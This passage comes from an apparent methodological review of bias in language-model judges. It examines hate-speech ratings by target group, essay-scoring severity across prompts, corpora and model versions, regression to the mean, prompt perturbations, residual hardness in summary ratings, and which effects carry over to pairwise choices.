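If people overstate the hatefulness of comments about gay people by 0.3 logits, an unbiased model will appear to understate it by 0.3 logits, an odds ratio of 1.35. If people understate the hatefulness of comments about Muslims by the same amount, the model will appear to overstate it, with an odds ratio of 0.74. This kind of error affects the results for every model, so it could explain why all nine deviated in the same direction on comments about Muslims, as could similar training data.

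The human scale corrects for each annotator's general severity but has no term for the target group, so it would keep a bias that most annotators shared. Its scores have a reliability of 0.94, but Kennedy and colleagues note that raters can agree on a biased assessment. Random noise is a smaller concern because, by the earlier formula for regression to the mean, it would add only about 0.06 logits of false DRF for each logit of real difference between the groups' average scores.

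Annotators' identities appear to have influenced the human scores. Sachdeva, Barreto and von Vacano (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that people in this corpus rated comments differently when the comments targeted a group they belonged to. *Variationist* (2024), which describes a tool for analysing language data, reports that the word "gay" predicted a hate speech label more strongly among straight annotators than among others, and suggests that straight annotators may sometimes have used the word as a shortcut for judging comments. If they made up most of the panel, the human scores for comments containing the word would be too high, and unbiased models would seem to rate those comments too low. This matches the direction of Sachdeva and Boudol's result.

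A different panel would probably have produced a different scale. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that toxicity ratings differed significantly when the annotators were African American or LGBTQ. An analyst could check whether this affects the results by building one scale from the ratings of people inside each target group and another from the ratings of people outside it, then repeating the test with both. If the two scales showed a model to be biased in opposite directions, the analyst would have to decide whose ratings to trust before calling it biased in either direction.

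We can be more confident in differences between models, because c(t) cancels when we subtract one model's estimate from another's. An error in the human scores therefore cannot explain why the estimates for comments about Black people differed between more and less capable models.

### Essay scores across prompts and corpora

Sunkavalli found even larger differences in severity. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. For the English essays, the most and least severe models differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, whereas two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

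The Brazilian essays answered eight different prompts, so the audit could measure how far each model's relative severity changed from prompt to prompt. The table shows the sources of variation in the scores, with the variances converted to standard deviations:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Essay quality within a prompt | 56.7% | 117 points |
| Model's general severity | 16.7% | 64 points |
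| Model and essay combined | 14.3% | 59 points |
| Repeats | 7.8% | 43 points |
| Prompt | 3.5% | 29 points |
| Model and prompt combined | 1.0% | 16 points |

The last row measures DRF by prompt, and its share of the variance is small. But all eight prompts came from practice for the same exam, with the same five criteria, so they differed much less than medical and coding prompts do. An average over 96 combinations of model and prompt can also hide an isolated problem. If one model were 100 points harsher on a single prompt and there were no other DRF, this share would be only about 0.4%. As with any panel, a shift shared by all the models would not appear.

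Severity changed much more between the Brazilian and English essays. The shifts ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and the analysis flagged five of 11 models (the provider had withdrawn the twelfth). The two corpora differ in language, genre, student population, rubric, score scale and the kind of human rater, and some of the essays may have been in the models' training data. These factors could explain why some models shifted more than others, except for any difference in strictness between the two human panels, which would shift every model by the same amount.

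Sunkavalli isolated one of them by having the models score 125 of the Brazilian essays again, with a single overall score instead of five separate ones. Although the essays and language were the same, severity moved by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the model. For several models, this was as large as the shifts between corpora that the analysis had flagged. Paraphrasing the rubric also changed the models' order of severity considerably in English (a rank correlation of 0.56, against 0.89 in Portuguese). A test for DRF by prompt type should therefore use the same rubric for both types, because otherwise the analyst can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the instructions.

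The results also apply only to the versions tested. Severity changed by 19 to 133 points in all five of the audit's comparisons between an older and a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, so a check after each update would take little work.

### Checking for regression to the mean

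The models seemed to score weak Brazilian essays too high and strong ones too low. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. In DIF terms, this would be a loss of sensitivity to quality.

But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern if the human scores were noisy. Suppose every essay in a set deserves 500 points, and human raters give half of them 400 and half 600 by chance. A model that gives all of them 500 will appear to score the essays rated 400 too high by 100 points and those rated 600 too low by 100 points.

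The English essays allowed a better test because two trained people had scored each one independently. Sunkavalli used the first rater's scores to sort the essays by quality and the second rater's scores to judge the models. In the example above, the second rater's scores would average 500 in both halves, so an accurate model would show no difference from that rater in either half.

On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 models still became harsher relative to the second rater as quality rose. When the first rater replaced the model, the trend on these sets went the other way, so the method alone does not create the pattern. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth, a set of long narratives, showed the reverse. The figures of +62 and −216 are therefore probably too large in magnitude, but some loss of sensitivity is real, and it depends on the kind of essay. This resembles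 non-uniform DRF between types of writing, although each set also had its own rubric and score range.

The same design would suit preference data. An analyst with two independent expert scores for each response could match responses on one score and compare the model's scores with the other, separately for medical and coding prompts.

### Small changes in the instructions

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined smaller changes to the instructions. Seven language models scored the same material with four versions of each judging prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. A graded response model gave each version its own discrimination and score thresholds but kept the quality of each response the same across versions.

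Choi and colleagues measure consistency by calculating how much estimated quality varies among responses that received the same score, then comparing this variation across the four versions of the prompt. A result of 0 means no difference, and they consider anything below 0.1 acceptable. For helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer2, the result was 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Qwen3-235B. Gemini's result for complexity on the same dataset was 1.08, so a model that is stable on one criterion may not be stable on others. No model was acceptable on every criterion.

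More detailed instructions usually helped. GPT-4o's result for the naturalness of dialogue improved from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when the model also reasoned step by step.

This measure can miss a change in severity. If the version with typing errors lowered every score by one point, responses that had shared a score would still share one, so the variation within each score would not change and the result would be a perfect 0. Directly comparing the thresholds and discriminations of the four versions would be a better way to detect DRF. Choi and colleagues leave DIF analysis to future work.

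They also found that models can be reliable without measuring what people measure. When the models rated images, the reliability of their quality estimates ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, but their scores barely correlated with human ratings.

### Judging difficulty after adjusting for quality

Models and people may have difficulty judging different cases, even when their scores agree on average. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared 17 small and medium-sized open-weight models with eight people who had rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each panel's scores and calculated the average distance between the actual scores and those the Rasch model predicted. They call this residual hardness, the difficulty that remains after adjusting for summary quality, rater severity and criterion.

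The two panels' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but for residual hardness it was only 0.09. With only the human experts and the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for hardness stayed at 0.09. The direction of the mismatch depended on the criterion:

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
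| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Cong and colleagues suggest that checking facts against the article is harder for models and that people apply more varied standards to coherence. If so, the human panel would be a better benchmark for judging models on factual consistency than on coherence.

Another possible explanation is that the Rasch model gives each summary a single level of quality for all four criteria. A fluent summary with false facts deserves a high score for fluency and a low one for consistency, so careful raters who all agreed about it would still differ from the model's predictions, and the summary would be counted as hard to rate. The study's own check is compatible with this explanation. Residual hardness tracked disagreement among people closely (correlations of −0.83 to −0.87 with weighted agreement) and disagreement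 among models less closely (−0.37 to −0.62). Giving each summary a separate level of quality for each criterion would help distinguish the two explanations.

Noise may also largely explain why the correlation between the panels is weak. If the hardness estimates had reliabilities of 0.2 for people and 0.4 for models, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.09. The contrast between consistency and coherence is firmer evidence, because it persisted when the researchers removed poorly fitting raters or fitted one statistical model to both panels.

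Residual hardness also doesn't show whether a score was too high or too low. To look for DRF, an analyst could keep the signs of the same residuals and average them for each model and prompt type.

### What carries over to choices

All four of these studies used single ratings. Severity cancels when a rater chooses between two responses to the same prompt, so the largest effects would disappear:

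| Finding from single ratings | In choices between two responses to the same prompt |
|---|---|
| Models differ in severity by up to 219 points | Cancels |
| Severity changes with the rubric, question order or corpus | Cancels |
| Severity changes with the group targeted | Cancels if both responses concern the same group |
| Models are less sensitive to quality on some essays | Remains, unless it comes only from how they use the score scale |
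| Models favour particular essays | Remains |
| Small changes in wording alter the scores | Remains only where they affect the two responses differently |
| Some cases are hard to judge | Probably remains, since the two responses may differ in difficulty |

Individual models prefer particular essays strongly enough to affect many of their choices. Between two random essays on the same prompt, a model's own preferences would typically differ by about 83 points, while the quality on which the models agree would differ by 166 points.

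There is less direct evidence from choices. Besides the length and position effects described earlier, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* estimates that GPT-4 favoured models from its own provider by 0.41 logits, enough to choose one of them over an equally good rival 60% of the time. The paper gives no confidence interval for this estimate. It also reports that correcting for judge effects raised the ability estimates of the provider's models, although removing favouritism should lower them. The printed interval for the position effect runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the estimate of −0.165 would be at the interval's centre if the upper limit were −0.076.

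None of these studies tested whether a model's preference for length, position or its own provider changes between prompt types such as medicine and coding. An experiment in which 12 models judged 350 medical and 350 coding pairs in both orders would require 16,800 judgments and cost about $70 at the average price per call in Sunkavalli's audit. Longer responses would cost more. Some of the pairs should contain padded copies of the same answer, as suggested earlier, to reveal any preference for length that all 12 models share.
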